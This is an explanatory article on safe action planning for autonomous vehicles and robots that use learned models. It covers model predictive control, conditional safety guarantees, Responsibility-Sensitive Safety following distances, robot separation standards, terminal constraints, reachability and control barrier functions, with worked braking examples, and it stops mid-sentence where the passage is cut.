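# Safe action planning for autonomous vehicles and robots that rely on learned models

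## How a robot plans with a model it assumes is correct

Safe action planning is the part of robotics and automated driving that deals with how machines choose their own movements without breaking set limits, such as a minimum distance from people, the edges of a lane, or a maximum gripper force. Many of these machines use a *planner*, software that predicts the result of each of several possible actions, rejects those that would break a limit, and carries out the best of the rest. Its predictions come from a *model*, a function that takes the present situation and an action and returns what happens next.

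Chemical plants and oil refineries have used controllers of this kind since the 1980s, mostly with simple models of slow processes. Cars and walking robots are faster and harder to describe, and engineers now often use a *learned model*, which is fitted to recorded data instead of derived from mechanics. Control theorists can prove that certain planners never break their limits, but the proofs depend on an assumption about the model's accuracy that is hard to check for a learned model.

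### The planning loop

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. For a car, these are roughly its position, heading and speed. An *action* is a command the planner can give, such as a steering angle, a braking force or a set of joint torques. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion of the machine as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where f gives the state at step k+1 from the state xₖ, the action uₖ and an uncontrolled disturbance wₖ, such as a gust of wind. A *constraint* is a condition on states and actions, written as g(x, u) ≤ 0. For a car near a wall, g could be the required gap minus the actual gap, so the constraint holds when the actual gap is at least as large as the required one.

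With these pieces the planner runs the following loop:

1. Estimate the current state from the sensors.
2. Propose candidate sequences of actions.
3. Predict the outcome of each sequence by applying the model over and over, so that the predicted state after one step is the starting point for the next.
4. Discard every sequence whose predicted states or actions break a constraint.
5. Score the remaining sequences by cost (time lost, energy, discomfort) and carry out the first action of the cheapest one.
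6. Measure again and go back to the start.

The number of steps in each prediction is the *horizon*. With thirty steps of a tenth of a second, the robot predicts three seconds ahead. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises making the horizon long enough to include the important consequences of the first action. For braking, that is the time the robot needs to stop. With a shorter horizon, driving fast towards a wall can look like a good plan, because the prediction ends before the robot reaches the wall.

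In *model predictive control*, or MPC, a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again. The remaining steps are a forecast that the robot doesn't have to follow. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, the next plan starts from where the drone actually is.

Implementations differ mainly in how they search. The simplest method, random shooting, simulates many random action sequences and keeps the best. It needs only a fast simulator. Other methods use the slope of the cost function to improve a single sequence repeatedly. They build the constraints into the search, which merges steps 2 to 5 into one calculation. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that slope-based methods work much better over long horizons but need a model smooth enough to differentiate.

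The company Aurora runs a commercial version of the loop on its self-driving lorries. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes a proposer that generates possible behaviours and a ranker that scores them. The lorry starts on the top-scoring behaviour, takes in new sensor data and repeats the process many times per second. The proposer leaves out any path that a lorry could not physically drive. The ranker bases its scores mostly on data on expert human drivers, supplemented by hand-written rules such as staying on the roadway.

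### Planning at runtime or training a policy beforehand

The main alternative to planning is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot observes directly to an action. Engineers usually train a neural network as the policy, either by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or by imitating recorded experts. A trained policy needs no search, so it can be much faster. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, a 2026 study of fusion reactors, compared the two approaches on the same control task. The best MPC planner, using a learned model, took about 42 milliseconds per control cycle on four processor threads, which was too slow for the reactor. The trained policy took 0.29 milliseconds and also scored better.

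A planner is easier to update than a trained policy. An engineer can add a new no-go zone to the constraints and the planner will apply it in the next cycle, whereas a policy generally needs retraining. A policy also has no step that rules out forbidden actions unless someone adds one, and it can behave unpredictably *out of distribution*, in conditions unlike its training data. Reiter and colleagues collected studies that compared the two on practical tasks. Most favoured MPC where the model was known, by less than 4% of cost in two studies and by 16% in another. Some favoured the trained policy where the model was poor, but they had not tried planners designed to tolerate model error.

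Companies mix the approaches. The robotaxi operator Waymo uses a learned model to generate the car's intended path, and a separate onboard layer then checks that path, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The layer tests each path against physics-based limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and is itself partly built with machine learning. This design still needs a model, because the checking layer has to predict where the car and everything around it will be to decide whether a proposed path risks a collision.

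### The three things a planner has to model

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 account of driving systems, describes the classical arrangement. Perception software detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, prediction software forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, and the planner then chooses the car's own path. Newer systems train these parts jointly, but the planner still depends on three kinds of knowledge, and any one can be wrong even when the others are right.

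The machine's own motion is the best understood part of the model. Mechanics supplies most of the equations for a car or a robot arm, and engineers often learn only a correction. Schoellig and colleagues write such a model as the sum of a term for prior knowledge and a term learned from data. When contact with soft or irregular material dominates, as in Lee's example of a robot that cuts food, the learned term must supply most of the prediction. Even good equations contain quantities that change over time, such as the load on board or the grip of the tyres.

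Other agents are harder to predict because the laws of mechanics don't determine, for example, whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Developers therefore mostly train models on recordings of traffic to forecast what these agents will do. The forecast may also depend on the car's own actions, since drivers make room for a vehicle that edges into their lane.

The planner also relies on an estimate of the current scene, produced mostly by neural networks that turn camera images and laser scans into a list of objects. Every forecast starts from this estimate, so a planner with a perfect model of its brakes will still drive into a lorry that is missing from the list. Smaller errors matter too. A car that estimates its speed as 14 m/s when it is travelling at 15 m/s underestimates its braking distance by about 13%, because that distance grows with the square of the speed.

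The difference between what the model predicts and what happens is the *model error*. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) write the true next state as the learned model's prediction plus an error that depends on the state and the action, and they warn that planners may exploit a model's inaccuracies. This can happen because the planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to choose a plan that the model wrongly predicts will be safe and quick over plans that the model predicts correctly. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the plan the planner chooses.

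### The conditional guarantee

A safety proof for a planner depends on assumptions. In the simplest case, a suitably designed planner satisfies the constraints at every step if the model is exact and the machine starts in the *safe set*, which contains all states from which the model allows it to stay safe indefinitely. Schoellig and colleagues call this the nominal setting and note that models used in practice are "rarely exact".

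Robust versions require only that the model's error stay within a stated *error bound*, and the planner leaves room for every error the bound allows. When engineers estimate the bound from data, it usually holds only with some probability. Srinivasan and colleagues, for instance, derive a bound that holds over all the steps of one plan with at least a certain probability, so the constraints also hold with at least that probability. The probability they can guarantee is lower over a series of replanning steps.

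All of these are *conditional guarantees*, which hold only if the model is correct. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a small example. A controller sets the flow into a water tank and must never let the level x rise above a maximum m. It makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The rule is to choose a flow f no greater than (m − x)/ε, the rate that would fill the tank in exactly ε seconds. If the level starts between zero and m, one can prove that it always stays there. The proof assumes the equation x′ = f, which means that the level changes at exactly the chosen rate. If a valve sticks open, the equation may no longer hold, and the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

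Engineers can find out whether the valve sticks only by inspecting and measuring it, not by doing more mathematics about the tank. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when the real system departs from the model. The possible departures they list include faults, uncertain sensor readings, disturbed actuators, dynamics simplified to make the proof manageable, and unrealistic assumptions about other agents. They also note that any guarantee has to assume some limit on how far the system can differ from its model.

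Conditional guarantees are still useful. Nobody can directly test whether a car will be safe in every situation it may meet, but a proof can reduce part of that question to a narrower one about something engineers can measure, such as whether the brakes will always deliver a certain deceleration.

### A car on a wet road

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a lorry is standing still 25 m ahead. The planner can either brake fully at once or coast for half a second and then brake fully. Hard braking is uncomfortable and the lorry may still move off, so coasting first scores better on the planner's objective. The constraint is that the car must stop before it reaches the lorry.

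A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The model uses a = 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, so the stopping distance from 15 m/s is 225/16, or 14.1 m. Coasting for half a second uses up 7.5 m of the available 25 m (ignoring the slight loss of speed) and leaves 17.5 m. Since this is more than 14.1 m, the plan passes the check and the car coasts.

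But the road is wet, and the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s².

| | Predicted by the model (8 m/s²) | Wet road (4.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance from 15 m/s | 14.1 m | 25.0 m |
| Brake at once, 25 m left | stops with 10.9 m to spare | stops with nothing to spare |
| Coast 0.5 s, then brake, 17.5 m left | stops with 3.4 m to spare | hits the lorry at about 8 m/s |

The impact speed is the square root of 15² − 2 × 4.5 × 17.5, which is 8.2 m/s, or about 30 km/h. The planner followed its rule and did the arithmetic correctly, but it used the wrong number for the brakes.

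Replanning does not help the car stop in time. While the car coasts, its position and speed match the predictions almost perfectly, because moving at a steady speed does not test the brakes. The first sign of trouble comes when the brakes engage, and by then the car needs 25 m to stop and has 17.5 m left. Lee makes the same point, writing that "replanning cannot create braking authority," with the example of a cart that needs 0.25 m to stop and has 0.15 m left.

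Coasting was safe only if the car could then stop within 17.5 m, which requires a deceleration of at least 225/35, or about 6.4 m/s². The model could therefore have overestimated the deceleration by up to 1.6 m/s² without harm, but it overestimated it by 3.5 m/s². With the correct figure of 4.5 m/s², the planner would have rejected coasting and braked at once, and the car would have stopped with its bumper at the lorry. To stop with any room to spare, it would have had to slow down before it was 25 m away.

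Simulations with more detailed vehicles show the same dependence on grip. Engineers express grip as a friction coefficient μ, and the strongest possible deceleration is roughly μ times gravity. The example's 8 and 4.5 m/s² therefore correspond to μ of about 0.8 and 0.46. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 study, simulated cars one second from a collision at 43 speeds and ten levels of grip. Below μ = 0.3, the crash was unavoidable at every speed. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, a 2026 test of MPC planners, ran a simulated car on a 2.4 km track where μ varied between 0.3 and 0.8 after a short dry start. A planner with μ fixed at 0.6 crashed after 262 m. Although that value was chosen as a guess for wet roads, it was too high for three of the five sections after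 the start.

Evidence from real collisions supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, a 2025 study of automatic emergency braking, replayed 925 crash cases in simulation. The braking system avoided 36.4% of the crashes without information about road friction, and 62.3% when it had that information and could use it to calculate how early to brake. However, the second version of the system also had one fewer condition for triggering the brakes, so only part of the improvement came from the friction information.

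## Writing safety limits the planner can check

The lorry on the wet road was standing still, so the safety limit was simply that the car had to stop within 25 m. But most of what a car can hit is moving. A limit for moving traffic has to allow for what other people might do and still be a formula that the planner can calculate for every predicted state.

### From "do not crash" to a condition on states

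The simplest g is the required gap minus the actual gap, as in the example of the car near a wall. The planner calculates it for every object at every predicted step. Engineers usually replace the exact outlines with slightly larger circles or boxes because the gap between those is quick to calculate.

Checking for collisions only at separate moments can miss one that happens in between. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m between checks, which is enough to pass through a signpost. The planner has to check the whole strip of road the car sweeps over, or increase the margin to cover the movement between steps.

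A distance check also doesn't compensate for a planning horizon that is too short. A plan can pass even if it ends with the car 5 m behind a stationary lorry and still travelling at 20 m/s. The limit has to take speed into account, for instance by requiring a gap at least as long as the car's stopping distance.

Some limits, such as not spilling a drink, are hard to write as a formula, so engineers may train a classifier on examples of violations.

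### Hard constraints, chance constraints and penalties

The planner can use the same formula g in three ways, which differ in what they let it trade for a faster or smoother trip.

| | Condition | What the planner can trade away |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | g ≤ 0 at every predicted step | Nothing |
| Chance constraint | probability that g > 0 is at most δ | Safety, up to a risk of δ |
| Penalty (soft constraint) | add λ × max(0, g) to the cost | Any amount of safety, at the price λ |

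With a hard constraint, the planner rejects any plan that comes a centimetre too close, however much time it would save. But sometimes every candidate breaks the limit, for example when another car swerves into the gap, and the planner then has no plan to return.

A chance constraint suits predictions that come with a probability. Suppose the error in the predicted gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. To keep the risk of violating the limit at δ = 1%, the predicted gap must exceed the required one by 2.3 m. For a risk of one in a million, it must exceed it by 4.8 m, and that figure depends on the far tail of the distribution, where engineers have little data. A planner that minimizes travel time will tend to use all the risk the constraint allows. Risk also accumulates over the plan, so a limit of 0.1% at each of thirty steps allows a total of up to 3%. A chance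 constraint also doesn't account for severity, so it treats a scrape the same as a crash at 60 km/h.

A penalty lets the planner trade a safety limit against other goals. If the penalty is 1 per second of delay and 10 per metre of missing gap, the planner will drive 20 cm too close whenever that saves more than two seconds. Putting more weight on the gap makes this rarer. In well-behaved problems, a large enough weight leads to the same plan as a hard constraint whenever some plan can satisfy the constraint. However, the weight needed varies with the situation, and very large weights make the search numerically difficult.

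Designers often combine hard constraints for collisions with penalties for comfort. They may also turn a hard constraint into a large penalty when no plan satisfies it, so that the planner returns the least bad plan instead of none.

### The following distance in RSS

The best-known attempt to write hard limits for road traffic came from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. RSS is separate from the software that weighs comfort and progress, and it limits the commands that software may issue.

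RSS doesn't try to predict what the driver in front will do. It assumes the worst behaviour within stated bounds and calculates the gap that would still be enough. For two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction, the gap is

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car brakes,
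- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time,
- b_min is the deceleration that the rear car will at least reach once it brakes,
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The derivation compares how far each car travels before stopping. The front car brakes as hard as it can and covers v_f²/(2 b_max). In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout the response time ρ, covering v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + a ρ. It then brakes, covering another (v_r + a ρ)²/(2 b_min). Because the proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The initial gap must therefore be at least the difference between the two stopping distances.

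An early version of the formula assumed that the vehicle travelled for the whole response time at the speed it reached at the end. This made the distance too long by ½ a ρ², so the error was on the safe side. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) sets out the correction, which an engineer at a parts supplier had found.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking from 21.5 m/s. The front car covers 25 m while braking. The required gap is therefore 43 m, slightly more than the 40 m that the "two-second rule" for human drivers gives at this speed.

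| Change to one value | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 63 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |

If a car's software calculates a 43 m following distance using a braking rate of 4 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car would in the worst case hit the stopped car in front at 10.75 m/s (39 km/h).

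The planner can use the formula as a constraint, d − gap ≤ 0. RSS also defines a *proper response* for when the gap becomes too short. For up to ρ seconds, the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

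Similar formulas cover sideways distance, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. For example, a pedestrian standing on a residential street gets a circle with a radius of 50 cm, the distance someone could cover by accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowing down at the same rate. A situation between two cars on the same road counts as dangerous only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. On roads with lanes, the car can work out its response to each other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit, so the amount of calculation grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

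### What RSS promises and what it assumes

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, but it cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one. A car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a motorway cannot ensure that nobody drives into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that avoiding such positions altogether "amounts to staying in the parking lot." They based their rules instead on the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable precautions but may expect reasonable behaviour from others. They proved that no collisions would occur if all road users followed the rules and the assumptions behind them held.

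The difference matters most for people outside the car. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches the crossing on green. RSS lets the car keep its normal speed. It must stop if the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, but if they step out too late for that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS. Another rule requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another, but such a manoeuvre may not exist. Obeying RSS therefore doesn't determine how often a car will be in a crash, because that also depends on how often other people break RSS's assumptions.

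Some assumptions exist only to keep traffic moving. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers on motorways commonly leave less than that. A car couldn't drive normally if it had to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden by the one ahead, so RSS lets it assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that driver swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped car, the follower may crash into it without breaking any rule.

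The proof about following distance also assumes the sensor data is correct, so it does not cover a vehicle ahead that the perception software has missed (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

Even the car's own response time is an estimate. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) measured it by making a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timing the reaction. 99% of responses came within 0.319 s when all the software ran on board, and within 0.450 s when a remote server planned the path over a wireless link. With these values, the example above gives gaps of 36 m and 41 m. The simulation left out the time that real sensors and object detection need. At ten planning cycles per second, a 99% value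 also means one late response every ten seconds on average, so a constraint that uses this value is not a strict guarantee. Dehler and colleagues consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very likely be on time.

### Slopes, ice and changing conditions

The most detailed published check of the following-distance formula is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019). The paper confirms the formula for common situations and identifies a case that it misses. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, employed Weast and supported the research.

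The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would have collided on the way. If the brakes in the example are swapped, so that b_min = 8 and b_max = 4, the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating for half a second while the front car slows down, and it closes about 2.4 m before their speeds match, so they collide if the gap is any shorter than that. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder, but self-driving cars with good brakes will often follow heavy lorries. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases.

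Their larger concern is the numbers that go into the formula. Grip depends on the tyres as well as the road surface. On a 10% downhill grade, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off a car's deceleration, so a car that brakes at 4 m/s² on the flat manages only about 3 m/s². If the car in front has already reached level ground, this alone raises the required gap from 43 m to 62 m. Bends also use up grip. A car with 8 m/s² of total grip that takes a bend of 80 m radius at 20 m/s needs 5 m/s² to turn, which leaves about 6.2 m/s² for braking.

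A planner could in principle look up slopes and bends on a map. Conditions that change while the car is braking are harder to handle, because the planner set the following gap before the change. The road may turn from dry to icy halfway down a hill, a puddle may wet the brakes, or the brakes may fade as they heat up. Knowing the average grip on a stretch of road doesn't help much, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind it, slightly to one side, is on ice. In an extreme example from Koopman and colleagues, both cars slide down into an icy valley. The front car slides up the far side, comes back down and hits the car behind, even though that car had left a large gap.

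Using worst-case values everywhere would cover more of these cases, but the longer gaps would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. Koopman and colleagues calculated that, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s, a car on ice would need to stay more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. If every car kept that distance, fewer than 180 an hour could use a lane. Even increasing the gap from 43 m to 62 m, as in the earlier example, would reduce a lane's capacity from about 1,500 cars an hour to about 1,080, for cars 4.5 m long. Other drivers would also cut into the longer gaps, and each time the car would have to brake to restore its distance.

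One alternative is to put probabilities into the formula, as a chance constraint does. Koopman and colleagues decided against this because it could lose much of the benefit of a proof. They also write that it "simply buries the problem" to call a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst.

They propose dividing the conditions in which the car may drive into many small sets, called micro-ODDs (ODD means operational design domain). One might cover flat, dry road and another icy hills. Each has its own bounds on braking and its own provably safe gap. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right set. The software would choose based on evidence such as the temperature, recent rain or a bridge ahead, and it would switch to a more cautious set before the car reached the bridge.

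This allows normal driving on a dry summer day while keeping the proof for ice, but safety then depends on selecting the right set. A car that classifies a frozen bridge as dry will use a proof whose assumptions are false. The 2019 work left the mathematics of switching between sets for later.

### Stating what other road users might do

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose b_max and the other bounds. So far, the industry standard IEEE 2846 has done more to identify which bounds developers need than to set their values. IEEE (2022), a professional body for engineers, published the standard in April 2022 and still lists it as active.

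The standard requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. An overview of the final draft from IEEE (2022) defines that phrase as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For each of several traffic scenarios, it lists the quantities that need a bound:

- When the car follows another road user, the developer needs a bound on how hard that road user might brake.
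- When the car drives beside someone, the bounds cover sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time.
- For a pedestrian crossing the road, they cover walking or running speed, how quickly the person might change direction, and response time.
- At a junction with a blocked view, they also apply to road users whom the car cannot see.

The overview gives these bounds as symbols, without numbers. A companion survey of research found widely differing values. Maximum pedestrian speeds ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 4.6 m/s for crossing a junction illegally, and one group of sources gave 12.4 m/s for running. Over two seconds, a person covers 3.6 m at 1.8 m/s and 9.2 m at 4.6 m/s. The overview found only two relevant numbers in regulation at the time. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations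 rule for automated lane keeping classes the car's own braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE (2025) has since published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for choosing and validating the bounds' values. IEEE (2026) reported in May that 2846a, an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user, was on sale as an approved draft and would appear in final form that summer. None of these documents covers errors in perception or prediction, which are outside the standard's scope according to IEEE's working group page.

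### Keeping robots away from people

Factories faced a similar problem with robot arms that work near people without a fence. The usual rule there, called *speed and separation monitoring*, requires the robot to keep far enough away to stop before anyone can reach it. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO, set out the calculation in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In its simple form, the protective separation distance is

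S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm that shares a workspace with people. The person's hand moves towards the robot at up to 0.8 m/s, and the robot moves towards the person at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot takes 0.08 s to react and 0.15 s to stop, C is 8 cm, and each position error is 2 cm. S_h is then 0.8 × 0.23, or 18.4 cm, and S_r is 2.4 cm. If the robot slows at a constant rate, S_s is about 2.3 cm and the total is 35 cm. More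 than half of that is the person's movement. If the hand moved at 1.6 m/s instead, the required separation would be 53 cm.

A planner can invert the rule to calculate how fast the robot may move at the current distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). With the same numbers, the robot may approach at about 0.5 m/s when the hand is 50 cm away and at 0.3 m/s when it is 35 cm away, and must stand still at 18 cm. Simpler installations use two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors both zones. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty, slows in proportion as someone comes closer, and stops when they enter the inner zone.

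ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes the calculation. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, in February 2025, along with a new edition of Part 1, which covers the robots themselves. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the new standard with the old, places the monitoring rule in section 5.14.5 and the distance formulas in Annex L. The annex is normative, so an installation that uses this method must follow it to conform. ISO's product page (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new edition.

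The standard also allows *power and force limiting*, under which the robot may touch a person as long as the contact is too weak to injure them. This suits tasks in which people and robots handle the same object, which would be impossible if they had to stay 35 cm apart.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard monitoring stops robots needlessly because it cautiously assumes that a person keeps moving at constant speed. Their alternative also measures the person's acceleration to forecast how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes. The robot then no longer has to stop for a worker who is already slowing down, but the safety limit now depends on a prediction of what that worker will do next.

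## Keeping a safe action available at every step

A plan can satisfy every safety limit up to its last predicted step and still leave no safe action after that, as with the car whose plan ended 5 m behind a lorry at 20 m/s. Suppose a warehouse robot is travelling at 2 m/s towards a shelf 1.05 m away. It can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. Its planner predicts only 0.5 s ahead, in steps of 0.1 s. A plan to continue at constant speed ends 5 cm short of the shelf, so it passes the check and the robot carries out the first step.

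The shelf is now 0.85 m away, which is too close to stop. The planner doesn't detect this yet, because after half a second of full braking the robot would be 10 cm short of the shelf. It finds that every half-second plan ends in a collision only after two steps of full braking. The robot hits the shelf at 0.77 m/s.

Lee's advice to make the horizon as long as a complete stop takes would prevent this. For machines with more complicated motion, however, engineers generally cannot tell how long the horizon must be, and a longer one takes more computing time, according to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026). The usual alternative is to keep the horizon short and add a condition on the last predicted state.

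### The terminal constraint

With this condition, the planner solves the following problem in every cycle. It chooses actions u_0, …, u_{N−1} that minimize

ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + ℓ_N(x_N)

subject to

- x_0 = the current state,
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) for every step i from 0 to N−1,
- g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for the same steps,
- x_N lies in S.

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, ℓ_N is a cost on the final state, f is the model and g contains the safety limits. The last line is the *terminal constraint*. It works only if every state x in S has an action κ(x) that satisfies the limits and leads to a state in S. Control theorists call such a set *control-invariant*. S must lie within the safe set but can be smaller. The simplest choice contains only states in which the machine stands still, because it can stay there.

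For the warehouse robot, κ is full braking, and S can contain every state in which the gap is at least v²/4, the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v. Requiring the plan to end in S changes the decision when the gap is 1.05 m. If the robot brakes at once, the half-second plan ends 30 cm from the shelf at 1 m/s, where it needs 25 cm to stop. If it waits for even one step, the plan ends 21 cm from the shelf at 1.2 m/s, where it needs 36 cm. The planner therefore brakes at once.

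### Why the next plan exists

The terminal constraint gives the planner *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The standard proof builds the next plan from the previous one.

1. At time k, the planner has actions u_0, …, u_{N−1} and predicted states x_0, …, x_N that satisfy all the limits, and x_N lies in S.
2. The machine carries out u_0 and arrives at x_1. *This line assumes that the real next state equals the predicted one.*
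3. From x_1, the remaining actions u_1, …, u_{N−1} lead through x_2, …, x_N. The planner has already checked these states and actions.
4. Since x_N lies in S, the action κ(x_N) satisfies the limits and leads to a state x_{N+1} that is also in S.
5. The sequence u_1, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N) has N actions, satisfies all the limits and ends in S. It is therefore a valid plan at time k+1, and the same argument then applies at k+2 and every later step.

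The planner can search for a better plan than this leftover one. If the search fails or runs out of time, the planner can use the leftover plan.

Line 3 also relies on the limits staying the same. They do for a shelf, but if a person steps into the aisle, states that the planner approved a moment ago may no longer be allowed. The limits for moving obstacles therefore have to account for the worst behaviour the designers assume, as the RSS following distance does.

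A small model error can make line 2 fail. Suppose the robot's brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, so it needs 1.25 m to stop from 2 m/s. It starts braking 1.05 m from the shelf, as planned. After one step it is 0.858 m away and moving at 1.84 m/s. The model's stopping distance is 0.846 m, so a plan still exists. One step later the gap is 0.682 m and the model's stopping distance is 0.706 m. No plan can now satisfy the terminal constraint, and the robot hits the shelf at 0.8 m/s.

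### Reachability: calculating the safe set in advance

For a robot moving in a straight line, the safe set follows from the braking formula. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a general method for calculating safe sets, and it can allow for errors up to a stated size. Lunardi and colleagues describe the method as a game in which the controller acts to keep the machine safe while a disturbance w pushes it toward breaking a limit. The designers choose the range W of values that w can take.

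The result is a *value function* V. For each state, V(x) is the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if the controller always chooses the best action and the disturbance is always the worst. If the limits depend only on the state, the margin at one moment is −g(x), and in discrete time V satisfies

V(x) = min{ −g(x), max over u of min over w in W of V(f(x, u, w)) }

A computer can start with V = −g on a grid of states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The safe set is then every state with V(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time, the same idea leads to a partial differential equation.

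If W allows disturbances that reduce the warehouse robot's braking by up to 0.4 m/s², V is the gap minus v²/3.2. At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the shelf, V is 0.25 m, so the robot can stop 25 cm short of the shelf even with the weakest brakes in the range. At 1.05 m, V is −0.2 m and the state is unsafe. The guarantee holds only for braking within the assumed range. With brakes that deliver only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s, but the value function would still classify a gap of 1.25 m as safe.

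While the robot operates, software can allow any proposed action that keeps V at or above zero under every possible disturbance, and replace any other action with the one that maximizes V. Looking up V is fast, but the calculation beforehand grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the warehouse robot and 10²⁴ for an arm with six joints, which has twelve state variables. Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems, and Lunardi and colleagues cite tests with up to 16 state variables, but these approximations have no formal guarantee.

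### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h also describes a set of safe states. It is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which says that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never decreases on the edge. The modern version extends this to the inside of the set. In every state, some action must satisfy

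h′ ≥ −α(h)

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Often α is just a constant times h. The machine may then approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and on the edge itself h may not fall at all.

Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies this condition keeps the machine in the set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine out, a controller that satisfies the condition also brings it back. This recovery is more useful when a robot has drifted over a line on the floor than when it has already hit a shelf.

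The condition is simple to enforce when the action enters the model linearly, as x′ = a(x) + B(x)u. Then h′ is also linear in u, and a safety filter can find the smallest change to a proposed action u_p by solving

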